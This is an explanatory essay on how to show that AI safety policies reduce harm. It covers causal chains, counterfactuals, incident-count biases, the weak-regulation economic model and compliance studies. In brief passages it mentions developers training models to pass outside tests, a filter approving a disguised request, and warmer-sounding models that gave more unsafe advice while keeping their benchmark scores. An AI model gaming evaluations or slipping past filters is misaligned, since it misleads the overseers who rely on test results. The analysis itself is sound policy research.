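# How to show that an AI safety policy reduces harm: the evidence needed and the studies that would supply it

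## What it means to say that an AI safety policy works

An AI safety policy is a rule, practice or safeguard that a government or company adopts to reduce some harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Common examples are tests of a model by people outside the company that built it, published plans for handling dangerous capabilities, requirements to report accidents, and filters that stop a model from answering certain requests. Such a policy works if less of the harm occurs with it than would have occurred without it. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it is hard to support because most of what governments and companies record about a policy, such as whether it is in force, who follows it and how models score on tests, does not measure the harm itself.

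Whether an AI safety policy works is a question for policy evaluation, a field much older than today's AI. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guide to evaluation, distinguishes process evaluation from impact evaluation. A process evaluation examines whether the people in charge are carrying out a policy as intended. An impact evaluation tests what changed, by how much, and how much of the change the policy caused. A policy can be carried out as intended and still have no impact.

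### The basic terms

Suppose that a legislature requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to let outside experts test each new model before its release. The law is meant to reduce the risk that novices, people without specialist training, use AI to cause an epidemic. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

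In this example, the law is the **mechanism**, the measure people propose to reduce a stated harm. The **outcome** is the harm itself, here human-made epidemics, which one can count in events, victims or losses.

The **counterfactual** is what would have happened without the law, over the same years and with the same technology. The **causal effect** of the law is the difference between what happens with it and the counterfactual. If Y₁ is the number of deaths from human-made epidemics over the next ten years with the law, and Y₀ is the number without it, the effect is Y₁ − Y₀, which is negative if the law helps. Nobody can observe both numbers, because the world either has the law or lacks it, so every method of evaluation has to estimate the missing one. The counterfactual includes the testing that developers already do, as well as their existing plans for managing risk. By the end of 2025,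 twelve companies had published or updated documents that set out how they would manage the risks of more capable models. The effect of the law includes only what it adds to the things developers would have done anyway.

An **indicator** is something easier to measure than the outcome, such as a test score, a compliance rate or a count of reports. For the outside-testing law, an obvious indicator is the share of dangerous questions that a model refuses to answer. An indicator can fail to track the outcome. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. An indicator should be called a surrogate only if it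 has been shown to predict how a mechanism changes the outcome.

A **causal chain** is the sequence of effects by which the mechanism should change the outcome, and each step in it is a **link**. Under the law, testers gain access to a model, they discover that it gives novices dangerous help, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back, novices get less help, and fewer attacks succeed. If any link fails, the links after it fail too. In medicine, for example, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, the screening saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness in combination with an existing care network that made sure they received treatment; diagnosis alone would not have saved their sight. *From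 Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) argues more generally for spelling out the causes of each harm, because without an explicit causal model, regulators may act on visible correlates of a harm and leave its causes alone.

**Validated evidence** comes from a study that could have found that the mechanism fails, and whose measures have been shown to track what they stand for. A developer's statement that outside testing improved its model is weak evidence, because the developer was unlikely to announce the opposite. A comparison of refusal rates before and after testing could have shown no improvement, but we learn little from it if refusal rates do not track what a persistent novice can get out of the model.

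### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a safety policy is working may mean any of four things.

| Claim | For the outside-testing law | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule exists | The law is in force | The text of the law and its start date |
| Firms comply | Developers give testers real access and act on what they find | Inspections and audits |
| The danger falls | The tested models give novices less help towards an attack | Experiments on what novices can do with and without the safeguards |
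| The harm falls | Fewer or smaller human-made epidemics occur than would have occurred without the law | An estimate of the counterfactual |

"Danger" here means the potential for harm. This is close to Bengio and colleagues' definition of a hazard as an event or activity "that has the potential to cause harm". Danger can decrease while the amount of harm that occurs stays the same.

Suppose that the law takes effect and every developer it covers complies. The testers find that one model can coach a novice through work that normally takes an expert. The developer adds filters, and a second round of tests shows that novices now get very little help from the model, so the danger from it has fallen. Meanwhile, a developer the law doesn't cover releases a model of similar ability with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that determine its outputs and run it on their own machines.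 Nobody can recall such a model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it without a company monitoring them. A close substitute like this is plausible, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the previous edition of their report, estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year. A would-be attacker switches to the open model, and the chance of an epidemic is roughly what it would have been without the law.

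It is also possible that no novice would have got past the laboratory work, whatever information they got from a model, in which case there was no harm for the law to prevent. We can't rule this out, because it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold novices back. In either case, the inspection records and test results would look the same as if the law had saved many lives.

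### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

A natural way to test a policy is to count the harmful events before it and after it. For AI this goes wrong for reasons that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, set out with the help of ideas from epidemiology. A raw count of incidents mixes the tendency of people to report them, the amount of use (which epidemiologists call exposure) and the frequency of harm per unit of use. One can write this as

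N = r × E × h

where N is the number of recorded incidents, r the share of harmful events that reach the record, E the amount of use, and h the number of harmful events per unit of use. A safety rule usually aims at h, but the count shows only N.

A change in the number of recorded events can be a poor guide to a rule's effect, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a rule cuts harm per use by 30 per cent in a year when use doubles and the share of events that are recorded rises by half. The count is multiplied by 2 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the rule appears to have doubled harm although it reduced harm per use. Now suppose a rule has no effect, while use grows by 20 per cent and the share of events that are recorded halves because journalists lose interest. The count falls by 40 per cent, and the rule appears to have worked.

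AI incidents can become more or less likely to be reported over time. The best-known public databases of these incidents draw mainly on news coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, points out that public attention brings in more reports just as use is growing, which creates a spurious link between use and reports, and that coverage of individual incidents may later decline as AI becomes routine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to investors, notes that such databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) observes of incidents involving children.

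Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations per year chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who had come to them for support. A search of the public AI Incident Database gave two full matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Both 2024 matches were individual suicides. Of the 2025 matches, six were individual cases, which included self-harm and suicidal thoughts; three were reports of safety tests in which a chatbot had given a bad answer; and three were composite accounts, including a statement by OpenAI about its users and a warning from the American Psychological Association. Because a composite account can stand for thousands of conversations, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The increase is therefore threefold if one counts individual cases, sixfold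 if one counts all matches, and more than five-thousandfold if one counts estimated conversations, and much of the difference comes from new kinds of report.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes ways to fix some of these problems. It suggests dividing counts by a measure of use, correcting for the days or months between an event and its report, and using internet search data to separate real changes in risk from bursts of attention. These corrections bring an analyst closer to h, but they do not show why h changed. Models become more capable from one release to the next, which can make them better both at giving dangerous help and at recognising dangerous requests, and people who start using AI late may ask it for different things than early users did. Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "mitigating" when use grows while harm per use holds steady or falls,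 and take this as a sign that existing safeguards are working. That is reasonable, but crediting any particular safeguard still requires an estimate of what harm per use would have been without it.

### Where the evidence stands

Very few AI safety policies have evidence of this kind behind them. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management practices "remains limited", partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. They consider it too early to tell how recent laws, including California's SB 53 and South Korea's framework act on AI, will affect company practices or "actual risk outcomes". It is also uncertain whether developers follow their own published safety frameworks. When the report appeared in February 2026, there were few outside assessments of this and no standardised external audit. One study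 of earlier voluntary commitments had found that companies kept them unevenly.

Evidence is also limited for resilience measures, which help a society withstand a shock and recover from it. For biological attacks, these include screening orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, and stockpiles of vaccines. Research on disasters and public health gives some reason to expect such measures to help, but Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against harms from AI.

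The UN panel, a group of 40 scientists and other experts, reached much the same view in its preliminary report of July 2026. It counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Some have no means of measurement, and others measure only what goes into a policy, not its results. The panel describes the evidence as thin and lists the effectiveness of these instruments among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

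Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the earlier report to support its judgement that current instruments are insufficient. The two are therefore not independent confirmations. In Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, critics ask why the panel dwells on the inadequacy of "largely untested governance frameworks" and does not build on instruments already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act. They object to the panel's emphasis, but in their own wording they concede that the frameworks are largely untested. They have a point, because an untested policy may be working well. Whether lawmakers should wait for better proof before they act is a separate dispute.

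### Why severe harm is the hardest case

The difficulties are greatest for severe harm, meaning rare events on the scale of mass casualties, which the outside-testing law is meant to prevent, because the record contains few such events or none. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a human-made epidemic is 1 per cent without the law and 0.5 per cent with it. The chance of ten years with no such epidemic is then about 90 per cent without the law and about 95 per cent with it. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the law halves the risk or does nothing would, after ten years with no epidemic, be only about 51 per cent confident that it halves the risk, so even a large effect like this would be hard to detect. The true yearly chance is also unknown. The UN panel reports that AI is progressively lowering the expertise that a biological attack requires, but that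 the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

Evaluators often make up for rare events by comparing many similar units, such as hospitals or towns, some with a policy and some without. Frontier AI has very few units to compare. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to only a handful of developers, and a law that covers all the developers in a country leaves none there for comparison. The many products built on these developers' models add less evidence than their number suggests. A fault in one model can spread to every application built on it, so thousands of those applications are much closer to one observation than to thousands.

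The technology being studied also changes quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the leading score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. A study comparing the periods before and after a 2025 law would in effect be comparing two different technologies. The *Second Key Update* gives the pace of development as one reason why researchers struggle to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions. Attackers change their methods too. A sound result about last year's safeguard on last year's model may not apply to current ones.

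Much of the relevant data is private. Developers know what went wrong in training and how their models did in internal tests, while government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Reporting laws provide limited help because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control, and do not require anyone to make the reports public. Someone evaluating the outside-testing law would want to know how often users got around a safeguard last year, and how many of them seemed to be seeking a weapon. Usually only the developer can answer these questions, and it has a stake in the answers.

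## Writing down the causal chain so that it can be tested

The claim that outside testing makes AI safer is too vague for any study to refute. A testable version specifies the mechanism, the harm, the models and people covered, the period, and what the policy is compared with. For the outside-testing law, the claim might be that giving outside experts six weeks of access to every new frontier model before release will, over the law's first ten years, lower the yearly chance that a novice with help from one of those models causes an epidemic. The comparison would be with a world in which the same developers continue their voluntary testing. The length of access matters because a law that gave testers only an afternoon would be a different mechanism, and the ten-year period matters because a fix to one model protects people only until a more capable model replaces it.

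The harm needs equally careful wording. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, studied only epidemics that lone individuals or very small groups start with engineered viruses, and left anthrax and state weapons programmes to separate analyses. Righetti's central estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 per cent at baseline. It rises to about 1 per cent if AI systems can coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody adds safeguards. Both figures are very uncertain. A rule about AI models can remove at most the risk that AI adds, so on these estimates a law that removed half of that added risk would still leave the yearly chance at nearly 0.6 per cent.

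### The four links

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, supporters of laws like this one believe that action when companies train and release models can reduce the risks from what people later do with them. For the outside-testing law, that position combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

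| Link | Assumption | What would refute it | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding:** the law causes testing that finds dangerous flaws | Outside testers have the access and skill to find flaws that developers miss | Testers report only flaws that the developer already knew about | Outside testers' findings against the developer's own findings on the same model |
| **Fixing:** findings cause fixes | Developers act on reports that they could dispute or ignore | Developers release models with the reported flaws unchanged, or had already planned the fixes | Flaws that testers report at once against similar flaws that they report some weeks later |
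| **Hindering:** fixes reduce what a misuser can do | A fix holds against someone who rewords requests or splits up the task | Novices do as well on harmless stand-in tasks with the fixed model as with the unfixed one | Novices who get the fixed model, the unfixed model or no model, by chance |
| **Harm:** less help from the model lowers severe harm | Misusers cannot get the same help elsewhere, and they needed it | Most people whom the fix stops finish the task with another model or with textbooks | Success by all routes together, with and without the fix |

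A supporter who cannot fill in the refutation column has not yet made a testable claim. No single study can cover the whole chain, because the comparisons involve different subjects. Finding and fixing concern how a few companies behave, hindering concerns what individuals can do, and harm concerns a whole population of possible attackers.

The finding link depends on which version of a model the testers see. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, includes a system's "affordances" in its causal chain for AI auditing. These are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Apollo recommends that auditors examine any proposed change to them. A model tested without internet access may give more dangerous help once the developer connects it, and a law that covers only the weeks before release would not apply to that change.

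### Multiplying the links

In this example, which uses invented values, the epidemic risk from misuse of the covered models would be 100 units without the law. Testing under the law uncovers flaws that account for 70 of those units and that developers would otherwise have missed. Developers fix half of these, which account for 35 units. The fixes stop 40 per cent of the misuse that relied on those flaws, or 14 units. Some of the misusers they stop succeed by another route, so total epidemic risk falls by only 60 per cent of the 14 units, or 8.4 units.

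0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.084

The law therefore removes 8.4 per cent of the risk from the covered models, although none of the four values looks alarming by itself. If those models carry only half of the risk that AI adds, the law removes 4.2 per cent of the added risk.

The product cannot exceed its smallest value. If nearly all misusers can switch to something else, making the harm value 0.05, the law removes 0.7 per cent of the risk, and even perfect finding, fixing and hindering would raise the reduction only to 5 per cent. A small improvement also raises the product most when it is made at the weakest link. Raising the finding value from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the total from 8.4 to 9.6 per cent, whereas raising the hindering value from 0.4 to 0.5 increases it to 10.5 per cent. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore study the link that looks weakest first, because a value near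 zero there makes the other studies unnecessary.

Each value, like the effect of the law as a whole, is an increase over what developers would have done anyway, and inspection records do not show what that would have been. Suppose, starting this time from the risk before anybody tests, that without the law developers would find half of the dangerous flaws and fix 40 per cent of those, or 20 per cent of all the flaws. With the law, they and the outside testers find 80 per cent, and developers fix 60 per cent of those, or 48 per cent of the total. The inspection records show the 48 per cent, but the law contributed only 28 percentage points of it. Multiplying the two improvements (0.3 × 0.2) gives 6 points, which is too low because the law both reveals new flaws and makes developers fix more of the flaws they would have found anyway. The safe method is to calculate the whole chain with the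 law and without it, then subtract.

### Where multiplication fails

Multiplying the values along the chain is exact if each value takes the earlier links as given. For example, one value would be the share of the flaws found by this law's testing that are fixed, and the next would be the share of misuse that those fixes stop. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the stages of an attack. If the probability for each stage assumes success at every earlier stage, the product follows from the chain rule of probability, and the stages don't have to be independent.

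An evaluator who multiplies averages from separate studies can misjudge the law's effect. Suppose half of the risk lies with careful developers, where testing finds 90 per cent of flaws and the company fixes 90 per cent of those, and half with careless ones, where both figures are 10 per cent. The averages are 50 per cent for finding and 50 per cent for fixing, which multiply to 25 per cent. The true share of flaws fixed is 41 per cent, because the developers whose testing finds more flaws also fix more of them. The product of the averages can also overstate the law's effect, as it would if testers mostly found obvious flaws and those were the least useful to attackers.

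*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that published efforts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. One of its examples is attackers who learn from failure. Someone whose first hundred attempts fail will design the next one differently, so a model that treats all attempts as alike will underestimate the chance of eventual success. An estimate of hindering from a single afternoon of testing has the same defect.

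A simple product also assumes that there is one path to the harm. Anterola and colleagues note that at some stages an attacker can choose among interchangeable routes. If the routes are independent and succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of getting through is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

which is at least as high as the chance by the best single route. With two routes that each work 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who can try both gets through 51 per cent of the time, and a safeguard that closes one of them completely brings this down to 30 per cent. With five such routes the attacker gets through 83 per cent of the time, and closing one brings this down only to 76 per cent. The same perfect safeguard is worth much less when there are more ways around it.

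Finally, the values can change in response to the law. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends mapping the feedback loops that amplify or dampen harm. In the running example, developers may learn what the outside testers look for and train their models to pass those tests. If this lowers the finding value from 0.7 to 0.35, the law's effect halves to 4.2 per cent, while test scores improve. A loop could also reduce harm, for instance if published findings teach other developers to avoid the same flaw. One multiplication cannot represent either loop, so the evaluator has to write a separate chain for each year and let one year's results alter the next year's values.

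### Paths that backfire

A rule can increase harm through effects outside the intended path. The causal chain misses this increase if every value in it is between 0 and 1, because the worst possible result is then no effect.

The most obvious of these is displacement, in which misuse moves to models that the law does not cover. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East, Cornell Tech researcher Benjamin Laufer describes how quickly an alternative can appear. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. Within weeks Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had released a model called Kimi K3 and made its full weights public. The episode makes it hard to assume that blocked users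 would have nowhere to go, though it does not show that any misuser switched or that Kimi K3 could do what the withdrawn models could. Google DeepMind accepts the general point in its safety framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote as saying that its measures protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

Displacement usually moves the harm value towards zero, but can also make the value negative. Anterola and colleagues argue that open weights can create more exposure to harm than public access through a company's own service. If blocked misusers switch to an open-weight model and succeed more often than they would have before, the harm value might be −0.2, and the law would add 2.8 per cent to the risk. This could happen only if the misusers had overlooked the better tool until the law led them to it, which is plausible for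 some novices but less so for people who plan carefully.

False reassurance is harder to observe. The essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* suggests that weak rules might make stronger ones politically easier, or might reduce support for them because people feel that the problem has been dealt with. Reasoning alone can't settle which effect is larger, but researchers could study the question by following later bills and companies' safety budgets in places that did and did not pass a weak rule. Buyers may also be falsely reassured. Hospitals or banks that buy an "independently tested" model may drop checks of their own that used to catch problems.

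Effort can also go into paperwork. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* describes firms that restructure their systems to stay below regulatory thresholds, and compliance that meets the formal requirements but changes nothing else. The loss to safety is easy to miss because the paperwork looks like safety work. If a developer moves ten of its forty safety staff to documentation, it has a quarter fewer people looking for flaws, and outside testers have to make up for that loss before the law has any net benefit.

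### The weak-regulation model

The best-known argument that a safety rule can backfire rests on a theoretical economic model, which Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) first circulated in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Gizmodo covered the paper in July 2026, the day after it appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (Yildirim, 2026, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*). Laufer stresses that the model does not measure any existing law.

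The model has two companies. A model maker builds a general-purpose system and brings its safety to a level β₀. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and may raise its safety further, to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is rβ₁, of which the model maker gets a share δ and the specialist gets the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

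Model maker's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the model maker, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to share revenue, and the model maker invests. Finally, the specialist either invests or walks away. If it walks away, both companies earn nothing.

The effect is easiest to see with r, c₀ and c₁ all equal to 1 and an equal split of revenue. Without a rule, the model maker brings safety to 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and each earns a profit of 0.1875. Now the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that minimum, but the rule allows the model maker to invest nothing. The specialist will still comply, because it makes a small profit, about 0.005, by raising safety from 0 to 0.49 by itself.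 The model maker collects half of the revenue and earns 0.245. The product ends up with safety of 0.49 instead of 0.50.

Lower floors can reduce safety further. With the same equal split, the formulas imply that the model maker gains by investing nothing at any floor between 0.375 and 0.5, so a floor of 0.38 produces a product with safety of 0.38, about a quarter less than with no rule. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the 0.49 example, the companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule. The model maker then brings safety to 0.245, almost as high as without the rule, but the final level is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split that leaves both companies some revenue, some floor on the specialist, set below the unregulated level, makes the product less safe.

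Rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. A floor of 0.5 for the model maker and 1 for the specialist doubles the safety of the product, and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without any rule. Both companies would have preferred this outcome, but without the rule the specialist would have cut its investment once the model maker had invested. The rule prevents that cut. The Gizmodo headline is therefore broader than the result, which concerns weak rules that apply only to the downstream company.

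How far the result applies in practice depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, safety is a single quantity, and one company's work can fully replace the other's. Laufer points out that a firm making medical software cannot easily identify weaknesses it inherits from the underlying AI model. If it cannot repair them either, it may be unable to meet the floor, which gives the AI model's maker a reason to keep investing in safety. The model also assumes that companies obey the rule and that safety brings in revenue. The link to revenue is reasonable for errors that customers notice, but much less so for epidemics, whose victims are mostly not customers. If a company earns nothing from some kind of safety and has no other reason to provide it, it will provide none without a rule, so no floor can make things worse.

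Laufer and colleagues' proof that rules can backfire does not cover the outside-testing law, because the law applies to the model maker. In a numerical example with three specialists, they find that a floor on the model maker alone slightly improves safety in all three uses. A similar problem could still arise if a developer tests less because it expects outside testers to catch its mistakes. If it cuts more testing than they add, the finding value becomes negative. Researchers can check for this by comparing the change in developers' own testing effort under the law with the change among developers outside it.

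### Three ways to write the chain

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging AI policies by the assumptions they share. Evaluators have several established ways to write down such assumptions, and each is useful for finding a different kind of mistake.

A **theory of change** is a table or short narrative that traces the steps from an activity to a final outcome and states what has to be true at each one. The table of four links above is an example. Lawmakers can read it without training, and it quickly shows which steps lack evidence. But the people who write a theory of change usually support the policy and tend to describe only what happens if everything goes well.

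A **causal diagram** has a point for each factor and an arrow for each direct effect. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that one factor does not directly affect another. The diagram is most useful for choosing comparisons. In the running example, arrows run from a developer's commitment to safety to how much testing it allows and how quickly it fixes flaws. Developers that allow more testing would therefore fix flaws faster even if testing had no effect on fixing, and a simple comparison between developers would give the law too much credit. A structural causal model adds an equation for each factor, so an analyst can calculate what would happen with and without the law. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends these models as a disciplined way to state assumptions and examine counterfactuals. Standard causal diagrams do not allow loops, so the analyst has to represent feedback with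 separate points for each year.

A **hazard-pathway model** starts from a source of danger and traces the steps by which it could cause harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) does this for six risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Touzet and colleagues review the tools that engineers use to trace such pathways. An event tree works forward from one event, branching wherever a defence may hold or fail, while a fault tree works backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A bow-tie diagram joins the two around a central event and marks the barriers on either side. System-theoretic process analysis describes a system as a set of controllers and feedback. It suits accidents in which no part breaks, such as when a filter approves a disguised request and the human who could overrule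 it responds too late.

Righetti's model is a pathway of this kind for the running example. It multiplies the number of people of a given type by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. In the scenario with AI coaching, the share of people with a science or engineering degree who could make a virus rises from about 1 to 11 per cent, and the share who would try doubles. A study of the outside-testing law that measured only laboratory skill would miss the second effect.

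Pathway models usually begin with what an AI system can do, so they leave out how a developer reacts to a law. For the outside-testing law, it makes sense to use a theory of change for finding and fixing, a pathway model for hindering and harm, and a causal diagram to choose the comparisons for both. Evaluators should add displacement, reassurance and lost testing effort before they collect any data, because someone who adds them after seeing the results can use them to explain away almost any finding.

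## Testing whether developers comply and change what they do

Most existing studies of the finding and fixing links show only what companies have documented in public, not whether a law changed what the companies did.

### From a legal duty to a coded record

The evaluator first defines the required act specifically enough to check. For example, "developers must allow outside testing" could become "at least two testers with no financial tie to the developer had access to the released version of the model for six weeks before its release." A developer can fail on the number of testers, their independence, the length of access or the version, so each needs its own yes-or-no criterion.

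Some legal duties are easier to code for compliance than others. According to a summary of California's SB 53 by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework, and must publish and explain any material change to it within 30 days. Anyone who keeps dated copies of a developer's website can check whether it met the 30-day deadline. The framework must also address risk thresholds, mitigation strategies and the use of outside evaluations, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a vague paragraph "addresses" any of these.

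The evaluator should therefore write the coding criteria before reading the records, with examples of what counts. The next step is to gather the same kinds of record for every company and have two people code them separately. The evaluator then reports how often the two agreed before they discussed their differences. Two coders who guessed would also agree some of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

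κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The last step is to estimate what firms would have done without the rule. This matters a great deal for AI laws because the state bills that have passed are the modest ones that mirror industry practice, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Some developers were already working with outside testers before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluation reports*, a list kept by the model-testing organisation METR, includes eight evaluations done in partnership with developers between September 2024 and November 2025.

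Suppose that developers release 20 covered models a year. Outside testers had early access to 8 of them two years before the law, 12 the year before it, and 19 in its first year. An inspector would report 95 per cent compliance. But the law added only 7 tested models compared with the previous year, and only 3 if voluntary testing would have kept growing by 4 a year. Company plans written before anyone proposed the law are better evidence of what firms would have done without it than this projection, because firms may start to comply early once they expect a law to pass.

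### Commitments to the White House

In 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, followed a procedure close to the one above. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on each one. A company scored 1 if, by the end of 2024, they had found its public documents showing that it did what the indicator describes. For "empower trust and safety teams", for example, a company had to identify such a team and document that it gave the team adequate resources or authority.

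The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The body of the paper gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which is too high given the individual company scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

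Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 per cent. If each gave a 1 about as often as 1s appear in the final scores, they would agree on about half by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.51, which is only moderate. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. They also refined their criteria as they scored, but they released every score with its justification and sources, so a sceptic can recode the data.

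The zeros are hard to interpret. Companies promised to publish what they did only in the commitment on public reporting, and the researchers used no leaks, news reports or outside analysis, so a company with excellent but secret protection for its model weights would score zero. Some of the 1s are also misleading. Fourteen companies got a 1 for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either.

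Even full compliance would not show that the commitments changed what companies do. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies report what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. To estimate the effect of the commitments, researchers would have to score the same indicators using documents from before the commitments, and do the same for similar companies that never signed.

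### Grading the written frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100 per cent, and a firm commitment earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the low grades are not due only to criteria that nobody could meet.

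The reliability of the scoring is harder to judge than in the White House study. One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed all the scores. Reviewers who can see an existing score tend to stay close to it, so this process doesn't show how often researchers scoring independently would agree. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

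These grades measure what developers promise, and their conduct can be better or worse than that. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual public summary of a model and its tests, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published the month after the model's release, no longer contained them. A developer can therefore improve its compliance by promising less. To detect this, evaluators should check conduct against earlier versions of a framework as well as the current one. SB 53 increases the incentive to promise less, because it sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

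### When the firm decides whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144 has a longer record than any of the frontier AI laws. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to commission a yearly independent audit of the tools for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and search for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

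Nobody knows how many of the employers the law covered, so the 5 per cent rate is not evidence of mass disobedience. The law applies only to tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether this describes its hiring, so the law may cover only one of two employers that use identical software. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may consider its tool exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers to hide. The study calls this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law.

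The 5 per cent figure is a poor measure of compliance because the compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law covered. If it covered one in twenty, the 18 reports would mean that about 92 per cent complied, and if it covered half, about 9 per cent. Both calculations assume that the law covered every employer with a posted audit, which is doubtful because one of them posted its audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not apply to its tool.

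When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of these said that the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York City. The law had changed what this company did, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had ignored the law.

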